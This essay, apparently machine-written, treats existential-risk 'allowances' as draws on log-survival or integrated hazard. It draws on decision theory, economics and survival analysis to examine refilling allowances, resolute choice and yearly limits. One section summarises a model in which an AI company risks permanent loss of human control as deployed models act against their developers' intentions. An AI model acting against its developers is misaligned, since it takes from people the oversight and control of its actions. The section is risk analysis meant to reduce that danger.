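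The objection is also weaker than it seems, because the size of the loss depends on when it is measured. Suppose one century has a 10% risk and another has a 50% risk. The chance of surviving both is 45%, and removing the 10% risk raises it by five points, to 50%, whichever century comes first. The 10% risk seemed to lower the chance of survival by ten points only because the calculation stopped before the century with the 50% risk. For someone who cares only about whether humanity survives to the end, equal draws within the same plan cause equal losses.

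The order of the risks does matter to people who also value each century humanity completes. If the 10% risk comes first, removing it adds 0.15 to the number of centuries humanity can expect to complete. If it comes second, removing it adds 0.05. If an allowance of 50% is all used in the first of ten centuries, humanity can expect to complete five centuries, compared with 9.5 if it is all used in the tenth. Any limit on cumulative risk has this weakness. Both plans use 50 points of summed probability and 50 points of first-failure probability, so changing the unit would not distinguish them.

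### What a draw is worth

The reply about bank balances is less satisfactory when people have to decide which risks to reduce, because they then need to compare the value of different draws on the allowance. The logarithm does this rather well. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives the example of two independent catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the first chance to 9% is better than raising the second to 80%, even though it adds only five percentage points instead of forty, because it raises the chance of surviving both from 1.6% to 3.6% rather than to 3.2%. In log units, the first improvement reduces the draw on the allowance by 0.81 and the second by 0.69, so the better choice also gives the larger reduction.

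Elga and colleagues also work out the best way to divide a fixed sum of money among several such risks. The most money should go to the risks with the lowest ratio of current survival probability to the amount that the money could add to that probability. This is the same as looking for the largest saving in log draw per dollar.

Counting in percentage points and counting in logarithms give similar results when the risks are small. In an online discussion of the study, Elga compared the same small gain, in percentage points, on two risks. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the first and a 99% chance of surviving the second, the gain is worth 10% more on the first. If the chance of surviving the first is 80%, the gain is worth about 24% more there. A commenter thought real extinction risks are low enough for simple addition. That is reasonable for risks of a few percent, but Ord's estimate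 of one in six for this century implies a survival chance of about 83%, which lies between Elga's two cases.

An older result in economics also gives some support to valuing risk reductions in log units. In *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996) discuss a player of Russian roulette who can pay to have one bullet removed from a six-chambered gun. Removing one of four bullets lowers the risk of death by one in six, as does removing the only bullet. People tend to value removing the only bullet more, but Pratt and Zeckhauser argue that a rational player should pay more to remove one of four. With three bullets left, the player still has an even chance of dying, and money is worth less to a player who dies. They call this the "dead-anyway" effect. The logarithm gives the same ordering, since removing one of four bullets raises log survival probability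 by 0.405 and removing the only one raises it by 0.182.

The match is exact if money is worth nothing to the dead. Let u(w) be the value of living with wealth w, and give death a value of zero. A player who pays m to raise the chance of survival from s to s′ breaks even when

s′ × u(w − m) = s × u(w), or ln u(w) − ln u(w − m) = ln s′ − ln s

The right-hand side is the saving in log draw, so for a given level of wealth, the highest acceptable payment depends only on that saving. If the value of life is proportional to wealth, the player would give up a third of their wealth to remove one of four bullets and a sixth to remove the only bullet.

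Pratt and Zeckhauser recommend that governments, unlike this player, correct for the dead-anyway effect. A government that treats a few very sick patients spends money raised from everyone, most of whom will live and could use it. This argument does not apply to extinction, which would leave no taxpayers with other uses for the money. In *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life*, Breyer and Felder (2005) re-examine the effect, which also depends on people being unable to trade wealth between life and death through annuities and life insurance. Humanity as a whole cannot make such trades, since no insurer would outlast it. Logarithmic prices may therefore suit an extinction risk better than a patient's risk. They fit an inescapable dystopia less well, because people would be alive and money would still matter to them.

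The logarithm is a poor guide to how large the allowance should be. Adding 0.1054 to a stock of zero means accepting ten more percentage points of cumulative risk, while adding it to a stock of 0.6931 means accepting five, so whoever sets the limit has to think about the probabilities themselves. Averaging logarithms over uncertain outcomes is also a mistake. A plan that is equally likely to leave humanity with a 90% or a 10% chance of survival gives it a 50% chance overall, which is better than a plan with a certain 40% chance. But the first plan's average log draw corresponds to a survival probability of only 30%, so a planner who minimised that average would choose the second, worse plan.

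People also find these comparisons hard. Elga and colleagues asked 2,072 participants to divide an imaginary $100 million among three independent existential risks. The participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. In one version, the researchers stated the factor by which full funding would multiply the chance of surviving each risk. The logarithm of that factor is the saving in log draw. Answers did not improve in this version, and 59% of the people who tried it failed a comprehension check, compared with about a third in the others. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete plans, each labelled with its overall risk. An authority could do this and still keep its own accounts in logarithms, by converting each plan's total back into a cumulative risk before decision-makers choose.

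## Counting the allowance in integrated hazard

Risk builds up daily over a century, and an authority may want to know how much of its allowance humanity has used by a particular day. For this it needs the hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that humanity has survived so far. Over a short period, the risk is approximately the hazard rate multiplied by the length of the period. At a hazard rate of 0.1 per year, the risk on any one day is about 0.1/365, or 0.027%.

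Let h(t) be the hazard rate at time t and S(t) the probability of surviving until then. In a short interval dt, a fraction h(t) dt of the surviving worlds suffer a catastrophe, so

dS/dt = −h(t) × S(t)

Dividing both sides by S turns the left-hand side into the rate of change of ln S, which therefore falls at the rate h(t). Since S starts at 1, ln S starts at zero, and by time t it has fallen by the total of the hazard rate up to then. This total is the integrated hazard, X:

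X(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h(u) du

S(t) = e^(−X(t))

The integrated hazard, X, can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. A hazard rate of 12 per year lasting one month gives X = 1, which leaves a 37% chance of survival.

Taking logarithms gives X = −ln S, which is the draw on the log-survival stock. If time is continuous and the hazard rate is known, the two units give the same number. A century with a 10% risk draws 0.1054 in either unit, whether the danger is constant throughout or comes entirely in the first decade. The integral also gives a running total within the century and can be broken down by something other than time.

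Integrated hazard is less convenient for a risk that someone takes all at once, such as opening a vial that may hold a deadly pathogen, because the hazard rate would have to be infinite for an instant. An authority can avoid this by counting the vial as −ln(1 − p) and adding that to the integral for everything else.

### The choice of calendar

Suppose an activity has a 10% risk of catastrophe per year, at a constant hazard rate. An authority that adds up yearly probabilities counts 10% for the year. If it adds up monthly probabilities instead, it counts 10.49% for the same danger, because each month has a risk of 0.874%. As the periods get shorter, the total for that same danger approaches 10.54%, which is the integrated hazard.

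Over ten years the differences are larger.

| Accounting period | Risk in each period | Sum over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 65.1% | 65.1% |
| Five years | 41.0% | 81.9% |
| One year | 10.0% | 100.0% |
| Three months | 2.60% | 104.0% |
| One month | 0.874% | 104.9% |
| One day | 0.0289% | 105.3% |
| Limit as periods shrink | | 105.4% |

The cumulative risk is 65.1% in every row. The sums differ because a period with integrated hazard x has a risk of 1 − e^(−x), which is less than x by at most x²/2. If a total integrated hazard of X is divided equally between n periods, the sum of the risks is less than X by at most X²/(2n), which approaches zero as n grows.

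A company with an allowance of ten percentage points a year would stay within its limit if its risk were counted yearly, but exceed it if the same risk were counted monthly and summed. As with the seven trigger pulls, the total depends on how the risk is grouped. Integrated hazard avoids this problem because the integrals for the twelve months add up to the integral for the year.

The term "cumulative hazard" in survival analysis can cause confusion because, when time is divided into separate periods, statisticians commonly define it as the sum of the period risks. This is the summed probability, so putting it into e^(−X) gives the wrong chance of survival. For two centuries at 10% risk each, the sum is 0.20 and e^(−0.20) is 81.9%, but the true chance of survival is 81%.

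### Adding up hazard by level of technology

Economists have used integrated hazard to study whether faster technological progress makes a catastrophe more likely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with a model in which the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. Technology advances without limit, and the hazard rate is always above zero. They call the integral of the hazard rate over all future time "cumulative risk", although it is X, not one minus the survival probability.

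Long-run survival is possible only if the total, here X, is finite, as with Ord's schedule. If the hazard rate starts at 0.1% per year and halves every century, X is 0.144 over all time and the chance of survival is 87%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add up the hazard level by level instead of year by year. Let A be the level of technology and v(A) the speed at which technology is advancing when it reaches that level. Crossing a small step dA takes a time of dA/v(A), so

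X = ∫ h(A) dt = ∫ h(A)/v(A) dA

The speed is in the denominator, so if technology advances twice as fast through a dangerous range, humanity spends half as long there and that range contributes half as much to X.

Suppose humanity has 100 levels to cross before technology becomes safe. The hazard rate is 0.1% per year in the first 50 levels, 0.3% per year in the next 50, and negligible after that. The table gives the integrated hazard on three paths.

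| Years elapsed | One level a year | Two levels a year | One level a year, stopping at level 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Cumulative risk after 1,000 years | 18% | 9.5% | 63% |

The faster civilisation has used twice as much of its allowance as the slower one after 50 years, but only half as much after 100. The civilisation that stops at level 50 never faces the higher hazard rate but faces the lower one for ever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard rate might fall, but humanity would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again, and enough repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

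Trammell and Aschenbrenner's explanation for why advanced technology should become safe is that "safety is a luxury". As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and their lives become more valuable to them, so a planner gives up more consumption to reduce risk. The hazard rate first rises with technology and then falls, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve economists use to describe pollution. In their model, X is finite only if welfare has an upper limit, however much people consume.

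They simulate this with a current hazard rate of 0.1% per year, the figure from the Stern Review. Humanity's chance of long-term survival is then about 65%, which corresponds to an X of 0.43. Next they suppose technology jumps ahead by ten years overnight. The hazard rate rises at once to about 0.12% per year, because in the simulation it has not yet reached its peak. But the jump also removes ten years of danger, which lowers X by 0.011 and raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

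The result depends on the assumption that everything affecting the hazard rate speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve over time at a rate that doesn't depend on technology. The hazard rate is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)², where t is time. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, X is 2 and the chance of survival is 13.5%, but if it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, X is infinite and the chance is zero. So if safety research needs time more than it needs advanced technology, a general acceleration may not lower X.

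### When the danger comes from advancing

The danger may come from developing a technology rather than from having it. The economist Charles Jones modelled progress as a game of Russian roulette, in which each advance is another pull of the trigger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cover this case by letting the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress as well as on the level of technology:

h = c × A^α × v^ζ

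Here c sets the overall scale of the danger, and α and ζ describe how the danger changes with technology and with speed, respectively. Crossing a range of technology still takes a time proportional to 1/v, so the draw for that range is proportional to v^(ζ−1).

If ζ is 1, the hazard rate is proportional to speed. Doubling the speed then doubles the hazard rate and halves the number of years, so the total draw on the allowance stays the same. Ten experiments that each draw 0.01 draw 0.10 in total, whether a laboratory runs them over ten years or in one. If ζ is 2, because experiments are more dangerous when many happen at once, doubling the speed doubles the draw. If ζ is 0.5, doubling the speed reduces the draw by 29%.

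Even when ζ is 1, speed can affect X indirectly by changing how much people spend on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that this tends to favour speed, but they warn that their formula exaggerates the effect because it assumes that every safety measure protects against many experiments at once, as monitoring wastewater for new diseases does. Some measures, such as protective equipment, have to be provided separately for each laboratory.

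Stopping altogether means humanity never takes the later steps, so it is the safest course if advancing is the only source of danger, but not if existing technology is dangerous too. The newer version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may be high. A passage from it in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) adds that this rate can be finite if the danger of experiments rises more than proportionally with their pace. Suppose that crossing a range of technology at speed v uses 0.1/v of the allowance from the time spent there and 0.025v from the experiments. The total is 0.125 at a speed of 1, 0.100 at a speed of 2 and 0.125 at a speed of 4, so a speed of 2 is best.

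### An allowance kept by the year

In these models, yearly limits can fail to enforce a cumulative allowance. In the example with 100 levels, a government that capped the hazard rate at 0.2% per year would keep humanity at level 50 forever, because the cap would rule out the period of higher risk needed to reach safety. The cap would look prudent each year, but after 200 years X would reach 0.20, as much as the slower path to safety uses in total, and it would keep rising.

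A yearly cap of 0.01 would spread the ten experiments over ten years. That would give people time to learn from the early ones, which could be very valuable, but would not by itself reduce the total drawn from the allowance. An authority that accounts for the whole span can count the danger of living with a technology per year and the danger of developing a new one per step.

But if the hazard rate never falls, the span has to be finite, because X over all time is infinite however low the rate is. Over the next 100 years, X is 0.01 for a civilisation that stops advancing at a hazard rate of 0.01% per year, and about 1 for one that advances to a constant 1% per year.

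### Integrated hazard at an AI company

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, applies the distinction between time and steps to a company that develops AI. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The company divides its computing power between making its models more capable, making them safer and serving customers. Danger builds up with every month at a given capability, because a model in use keeps getting chances to act against its developers' intentions. Danger also comes with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, K, which reduces both dangers in the same proportion:

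hazard rate = (danger per month + danger per step × speed) × e^(−K)

Adding this up over the period of rapid progress gives X, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−X). Gan's main scenario lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75% probability of catastrophe, so X is 1.386. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as an assumption, not an estimate.

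In the best plan Gan found that doesn't slow research, customers give up services so the company can do more safety work. More than a third of the computing power goes to safety at first, when new safety knowledge can still protect against almost all of the danger ahead, and the share falls later. The plan reduces X by 48.5%. Gan also calculates the result for other starting probabilities, assuming the same proportional cut.

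| Probability at full speed | X at full speed | X under the plan | Probability under the plan | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.051 | 0.026 | 2.6% | 2.4 |
| 10% | 0.105 | 0.054 | 5.3% | 4.7 |
| 25% | 0.288 | 0.148 | 13.8% | 11.2 |
| 60% | 0.916 | 0.472 | 37.6% | 22.4 |
| 75% | 1.386 | 0.714 | 51.0% | 24.0 |
| 90% | 2.303 | 1.185 | 69.4% | 20.6 |

When the probability of catastrophe is low, halving the integrated hazard, X, nearly halves that probability. At 90%, cutting X by almost half lowers the probability by less than a quarter. The reduction in percentage points is largest when the starting probability is about 75%. Someone told that a safety plan "halves the danger" therefore needs to know the starting probability to tell how much of an allowance the plan saves. It saves 0.67 units of X at 75% but only 0.05 at 10%.

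Gan's model also differs from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's on whether going slower helps, because safety knowledge accumulates over time. Taking one percentage point of computing power away from capability research lowers X by 0.0100 because the company learns more before it reaches each level, but raises X by 0.0018 because the company spends longer at each level. If safety research were only a tenth as productive as assumed, these figures would be 0.0056 and 0.0090, and slowing down would increase the total danger. The two effects are equal when safety research is about 16% as productive as assumed, but nobody has measured its productivity well.

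The AI Futures Project has proposed a monthly ceiling on risk. In Gan's model, a slower company has a lower hazard rate in each month until the faster one would have finished, whether or not slowing down lowers X. A monthly ceiling would therefore favour the slower company even when it runs more risk overall.

The total also depends heavily on when counting stops. Gan's main scenario assumes that danger ends once AI reaches a certain level. If danger instead continues past that level and declines only as safety knowledge grows, the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 99.98%. One of Gan's plans reduces this by less than one percentage point, to 99.25%, but raises the chance of survival from about one in 5,000 to about one in 130.

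### A hidden stock of survival

The unit so far measures what humanity uses but doesn't establish whether there is anything to use up. The statistician Nozer Singpurwalla gave the most literal answer in *The hazard potential* (2006), which describes failure as the running out of a resource. Each item starts with an unknown amount of this resource, which he calls its hazard potential. The integrated hazard is the amount consumed so far, and the hazard rate is how fast the item consumes it. The item fails when it has consumed all of it.

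The mathematics, which he sets out in *On competing risk and degradation processes* (2006), takes one line. Let R be the hidden amount, and suppose that the chance of R exceeding any number x is e^(−x). This is an exponential distribution with an average of 1. Then

S(t) = e^(−X(t)) = the probability that R exceeds X(t)

Of 100 worlds that face a 10% risk in each of two centuries, 10 start with less than 0.1054 units and fail in the first century. Another 9 start with between 0.1054 and 0.2107 units and fail in the second. The other 81 start with more and survive both.

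The exponential distribution follows from the survival formula, not from observations of machines or civilisations, so the description fits anything with a known hazard rate, including things that never wear out. If an old machine is more likely to fail than a new one, that is because it consumes the resource faster, not because it has less left on average.

In fact, the expected amount left never falls. Given that an item has consumed x and is still working, the chance that it has more than y left is

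e^(−(x + y)) / e^(−x) = e^(−y)

If endowments are exponentially distributed with a mean of 1 unit, an item that has not yet failed is as likely as a new item to have more than y units left. Its average remainder is therefore 1 unit at the start, after it has consumed 0.1 units and after it has consumed 5. Consumption reduces the amount left, but survival is evidence that the item started with more than expected, and these effects cancel exactly. For example, after an item has consumed 2 units without failing, the best estimate of its original endowment is 3 units instead of 1.

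Other distributions behave differently. If the endowment were equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2 units, the average would again be 1 at the start. But an item that had consumed 1 unit would have 0.5 left on average, and one that had consumed 1.8 would have 0.1.

### Eating a cake of unknown size

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a country extracts oil, or a person eats a cake, without knowing how much there is. *How to eat a cake of unknown size* (Kumar, 2005) analyses this problem using the hazard rate per unit eaten, which is the chance that the cake runs out with the next small bite, given that it has lasted so far.

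The best plan depends on how this hazard changes. If the cake has a maximum possible size and the hazard rises without limit as the eater approaches that size, she should eat less and less. If the size has an exponential distribution, the hazard is constant. Following earlier work by Glenn Loury, Kumar proves that eating at a constant rate for ever is the best plan if and only if the size has this distribution.

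Suppose a country has an oil field with an expected size of 100 barrels and discounts the future at 2% per year, and the benefit from oil grows with the square root of consumption. If the field's size follows an exponential distribution, then by Kumar's formula the country should extract 2 barrels a year for as long as the oil lasts. If there is still oil after 50 years, the country will have extracted the 100 barrels it originally expected, and it should continue at 2 a year. If the country knew that the field held exactly 100 barrels, it would start at 4 a year and slow to 2 after 17 years and about 0.5 after 50.

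Kumar calls a constant hazard "clearly unrealistic in the face of an ultimately finite stock". The more oil a country has already pumped, the more likely exhaustion should become. Unlike an oil field, the hazard potential has no upper limit, and its hazard per unit consumed is always 1, even though Singpurwalla describes it as a resource that runs out.

### The hidden endowment and the chosen allowance

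Ord's budget and Singpurwalla's resource both go down by the integrated hazard, but Ord's budget is a known number that people choose, while Singpurwalla's resource is a random amount that nobody chooses or observes. An authority that accepts a 10% cumulative risk starts with 0.1054 units and has 0.0554 left after using 0.05. After the same reduction, the expected remainder of Singpurwalla's resource is still 1.

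A catastrophe happens when the hidden endowment runs out, whereas people have to stop under a rule when the allowance runs out. Out of 100 civilisations that plan to use an allowance of 0.1054 in full, 10 suffer a catastrophe before they finish. The other 90 reach the limit unharmed, and on average they still have a full unit of the hidden endowment left.

Accepting a 10% cumulative risk means stopping at the level of consumption that would exhaust one hidden endowment in ten. A 50% allowance, which is 0.693 units, would exhaust half of them. People have to decide which probability to accept, and they can then use the exponential distribution to convert it into a number of units.

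A generation that inherits a used-up allowance faces no more danger from its next draw than the founders faced from their first. Another 0.1054 units of integrated hazard would still carry a 10% risk of catastrophe. Earlier draws have not raised that risk, so any reason for this generation to stop comes from the limit someone set for the whole span.

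## The view that there is no lasting stock to deplete

A generation that inherits a used-up allowance can fairly ask why it should stop taking AI risks. Some people think it has no reason to, because the allowance was never a lasting stock. They may hold that surviving refills the allowance, or that an authority should limit the risk in each period without keeping a running total.

### Refilling after survival

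The commenter who debated risk contracts with SquirrelInHell gave the example of someone who drives to the cinema on Friday and comes home safely. On Thursday, the trip seemed to add about one in ten million to their risk of death, but by Saturday they know it did them no harm. The commenter concluded that "the budget replenishes", so this person can plan next week's trip with a full allowance.

SquirrelInHell replied, "Not at all." If a draw is the share of possible futures that an action spoils, the drive spoiled one in ten million of the futures open on Thursday, and returning safely does not restore them. The commenter answered that a roulette player who survives a pull still has their whole remaining future, because the branch in which they died is no longer part of it.

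Both descriptions are correct. SquirrelInHell counts shares of the futures open at the start, while the commenter counts shares of those open now. They disagree about which count should guide a survivor's next choice. Arithmetic cannot settle that, but it can show the consequences of using each count.

Suppose humanity accepts a cumulative risk of 10%, then runs a 4% risk and survives.

| What is left of the allowance | At the start | After surviving the 4% risk |
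|---|---|---|
| In percentage points, judged from the start | 10 | 6 |
| As a risk the survivors may run, judged now | 10% | 6.25% |
| In log units | 0.1054 | 0.0645 |
| If survival refills the allowance | 10% | 10% |

Of 100 worlds, 96 are left, and the original limit allows six more to end, which is 6.25% of those left. In log units, the original allowance was 0.1054 and 0.0408 has been used, which leaves 0.0645. Survivors who start from the 6.25% get the same figure, since −ln(1 − 0.0625) is also 0.0645.

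So survival does increase the remaining allowance when it is stated as a risk to the survivors, but only by a quarter of a percentage point here. The effect is larger with a large allowance. If humanity has used 40 points of a 50% allowance, 10 points remain as judged from the start, but the survivors are allowed a risk of 16.7%, the same as one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette. An authority should accept this part of the commenter's argument and have survivors state their remaining allowance as a risk to themselves, although the log balance still never rises.

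Restoring the full 10% allowance after the 4% risk would raise the permitted cumulative risk to 13.6%. If humanity keeps restoring the allowance, the original limit soon does little to constrain total risk.

| Decades | Cumulative risk if the 10% has to last | Cumulative risk with a fresh 10% each decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 19% |
| 5 | 10% | 41% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 10% | 99.997% |

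After five decades, a civilisation that refills its allowance each decade has used 0.527 log units, five times the original stock. It could use the same argument to refill more often, since the cinema-goer had a full allowance again the next day. If it used up and refilled its allowance every year, it would reach a cumulative risk of 41% in five years.

If the allowance refills after every action, it limits only the size of a single action. A company that wants to run a 50% risk can then divide it into seven steps of 9.4% each. The company therefore gains by splitting its experiments, whereas under simple addition it could make its draw look smaller by merging them.

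Clinical trials follow SquirrelInHell's rule. Under Lan and DeMets's method, each look at the data uses up its share of the permitted error even if it produces no false alarm, because the researchers have promised to limit error across the whole trial.

### Weighing only what lies ahead

The commenter proposed dropping allowances altogether, rather than granting a fresh 10% every decade. Under this proposal, a risk is taken whenever its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, which can be a cautious policy.

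In a simple example, a civilisation has five decades left before an unavoidable end. An ordinary decade is worth 1 unit. A dangerous programme raises a decade's value to 1.3 units, but carries a 10% risk of catastrophe at the start of each decade in which it runs.

| When the programme runs | Expected value | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 5.00 | 0% |
| Last decade only | 5.17 | 10% |
| Last two decades | 5.22 | 19% |
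| Last three decades | 5.17 | 27% |
| All five decades | 4.79 | 41% |

Running the programme in the last two decades is best, and running it throughout is worse than never running it. A planner who recalculates each decade, with no record of past risk, reaches the same plan. At the start of the third decade, taking a 10% risk would bring an expected loss of 0.32 units and an expected gain of 0.27. At the start of the fourth, the expected loss is only 0.22 because there is less future to lose, so the risk is worth taking.

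This planner doesn't need an allowance. A 10% ceiling would rule out the best plan and leave the planner about 0.05 units worse off. But the method requires everyone to agree on what the future is worth and to act together. People often want a ceiling because they don't expect either the agreement or the joint action.

A person who cares about the ceiling itself, by contrast, decides whether to accept another 5% risk by looking at how much risk the rest of the plan contains. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* explains that the philosopher Edward McClennen called the opposite requirement separability. A person satisfies it if they choose at each point as they would if the rest of the sequence were a new problem with no history.

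The strictest form of the refilling argument relies on separability, which requires the survivors to treat their next decade as a new problem. Viewed that way, it looks exactly like the founders' first decade, so if the founders could run a 10% risk, the survivors can too. Anyone who defends a lasting allowance therefore has to reject separability, at least for total risk.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defended people who reject separability, using an example from a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Separability rules out this pair of preferences, because the two choices differ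 only in the other 89% of cases, where the player gets $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second, whichever option they pick.

The conflict appears when the second choice takes place in two stages. The first draw gives the player an 89% chance of leaving with nothing. If she gets past it, she chooses between $1 million for certain and a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million. She planned to gamble before the draw, but once past it she may well prefer the certain million.

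Machina used "consequentialism" for the assumption that she should now ignore the 89% risk. He thought that people with these preferences feel a past risk is "gone in the sense of having been consumed" but not irrelevant. Such a player still includes the 89% risk in her calculation after escaping it, so she compares the same two complete gambles as before and sticks to her plan.

This is close to SquirrelInHell's idea of a draw, but in the Allais case, counting past risk makes the player bolder. Gambling raises her chance of ending with nothing from 89% to 90% when judged from the start, but from zero to 9.1% when judged after the first draw. An allowance has the opposite effect, because past risk leaves survivors with less room for new risk. So Machina offers a way to count past risk consistently, but anyone who wants past risk to favour caution needs a separate reason.

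### Keeping to a plan

If each generation applies the same ceiling only to its own future, the founders' plan is never carried out. The founders intend to take a 10% risk in the first decade and then stop. The survivors find that another 10% risk is within the ceiling, and they take it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the general problem that a series of choices can serve someone's concerns badly even when each choice seems to serve them well.

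Lotito illustrates it with an example from the economist Peter Hammond. A person is thinking of trying an addictive drug. Their first choice is to take it for a while and stop before it does harm, their second is never to start, and their last is to become an addict. Once they have started, however, they will prefer to continue.

A myopic person ignores this change and becomes an addict, while a sophisticated person predicts it and never starts. McClennen added resolute choice, in which the person starts, then stops as planned even though they would now rather continue, and so gets the outcome they originally wanted most.

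Founders with a dangerous technology face much the same options. If they are myopic and their successors refill the allowance, the cumulative risk reaches 41% in five decades. Sophisticated founders would see that even if the first decade carries no risk, four later decades at 10% each bring the cumulative risk to 34%. They might decide not to develop the technology, or work on institutions that bind their successors. Resolute generations could use the technology and still keep the cumulative risk within 10%.

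*McClennen on Resolute Choice* reports McClennen's argument for being resolute, which is that a good plan can be defended both when someone makes it and when they have to act on it. Coordinating over time saves scarce resources that the person values at both times. This is persuasive for one person, who exercises the restraint and also enjoys the result. It is harder to apply to generations, because the survivors already have whatever the founders' caution gave them and can no longer lose it.

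But the survivors will have successors too. Suppose the plan splits the 10% allowance equally in log units across five decades, which allows a risk of about 2.1% in each. The table shows how people at the start of the second decade would judge the risk over the remaining four.

| What people do from the second decade on | Cumulative risk over the four decades |
|---|---|
| Everyone keeps to the plan | 8.1% |
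| The second decade runs 10%, and later ones keep to the plan | 15.5% |
| Every decade runs 10% | 34.4% |

People in the second decade have a strong reason to want a rule that everyone keeps. They may be tempted to break it once and hope that their successors keep it, but their successors could then cite their example. McClennen's defence therefore applies to generations only to the extent that each one believes its restraint makes later restraint more likely.

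Some decision theorists would object that it is irrational to let past risk count. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (Thoma 2018) examines the argument for this view. The argument requires a person to choose, at every step, whatever they then prefer among the options still open, and also to end up with the overall gamble they would have picked if they had settled everything at the start. A person with Allais preferences cannot always do both, and the argument concludes that they should change their preferences.

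Thoma replies that the two requirements depend on different views of what the player is trying to achieve. If the player's aims concern the gambles still open to her, she has no reason to take account of a gamble that is already over. If they concern the original gamble, she has no reason to choose as if the past had not happened. Each view supports one requirement and undermines the other, so neither gives her a reason to satisfy both.

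A second accusation is that the player would pay to bind herself in advance, and so accept a sure loss. Thoma finds this more promising, but it works only if outcomes matter and the gambles themselves do not. In that case, the player could have kept to her plan without paying or changing her preferences.

If Thoma is right, this argument does not show that survivors are irrational to count past risk, or to refill the allowance if they care only about the risks they still face. Thoma also points out that if people can value gambles for their own sake, someone with a strong enough desire for certainty could prefer a guaranteed result to a gamble that turns out better whatever happens, and nobody could call that a mistake. A ceiling on total risk is easier to defend by its results. Of 100 civilisations that keep to a 10% limit, at least 90 survive the five decades, compared with about 59 of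 100 that refill the allowance each decade and use it all.

### Limiting each century instead of the total

Thorstad holds the "no stock" view for a different reason. He thinks it is a mistake to focus on cumulative risk at all. He criticizes a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined Earth supporting a billion people at a time for another billion years, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Bostrom argued that lowering the risk of catastrophe by only one-millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would be worth at least 100 million lives in expectation.

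This is the case behind Thorstad's warning that a small change in the total can require an enormous change in each century. Even in the most favourable case, where the reduction raises the chance of survival from zero, humanity would need a 10⁻⁸ chance of getting through ten million centuries. If r is the risk per century and stays constant, this means

(1 − r)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻⁸

r ≈ 18.42 / 10,000,000 ≈ 1.84 × 10⁻⁶

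Thorstad gives about 1.6 in a million, but direct calculation gives 1.84. The difference does not affect his argument. Ord's estimate of one in six for this century is about 90,000 times the calculated figure.

This argument depends heavily on the assumption that the rate of risk is constant. One reader responded online by dividing the future into two stages. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a one-in-10,000 chance of lasting the full billion. Raising the first chance from 1% to 1.01% then raises the chance of lasting a billion years by 10⁻⁸, even if the risk in the distant future stays the same. Thorstad largely sets aside the possibility that risk is high now and will soon fall to a permanently low level, which he calls the Time of Perils Hypothesis.

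His doubt that people today can do much about distant risks also makes a large difference to the value of safety work. He reworks an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the value of spending $250 billion to cut biological risk by 1%. With a total existential risk of 1% per century, one version of the model gives a cost of $30 to $1,500 per year of life saved if the cut applies to every century, and $3,000 to $150,000 if it applies only to the present one. The second range is 100 times higher because humanity can expect to last about a hundred centuries at that level of risk, and the spending protects only one of them.

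This is a good reason not to credit today's projects with safety in the distant future, but a weaker reason to give up a limit on total risk. A generation that controls only its own century can still ask what would happen if every later generation followed the same rule. *What is existential security* quotes Ord's answer that, at a constant 1% risk per century, humanity would last 100 centuries on average. It would have a 50% chance of surviving 69 centuries, a 37% chance of surviving 100, and about a 10⁻⁴³⁶⁴⁸ chance of surviving Bostrom's ten million. By the same arithmetic, a 10% allowance that refills every decade gives humanity an average of ten decades.

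A separate limit for each century can control the total risk if the limits fall fast enough. A government could follow Ord's falling schedule by looking up its own century's figure, without tracking how much risk earlier centuries had taken. The schedule allows the tenth century, for example, a risk of 0.39%. People living then could still object that the founders were allowed 1%. The cap on total risk restricts them even though no one keeps a running total.

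### Yearly limits in aviation, nuclear power and AI

Safety regulators often limit the rate of accidents without tracking how much risk people have already survived. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites the US aviation standard, which allows fewer than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours, or per 114,155 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. With 10,000 aircraft always in the air, the limit would allow about one such accident every 11 years.

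A rate suits aviation because flying continues after a crash. The regulator wants few accidents per year for as long as people fly, and the risk taken in a safe year does not need to be deducted from a total allowance. Extinction has no long-run rate because it can happen only once.

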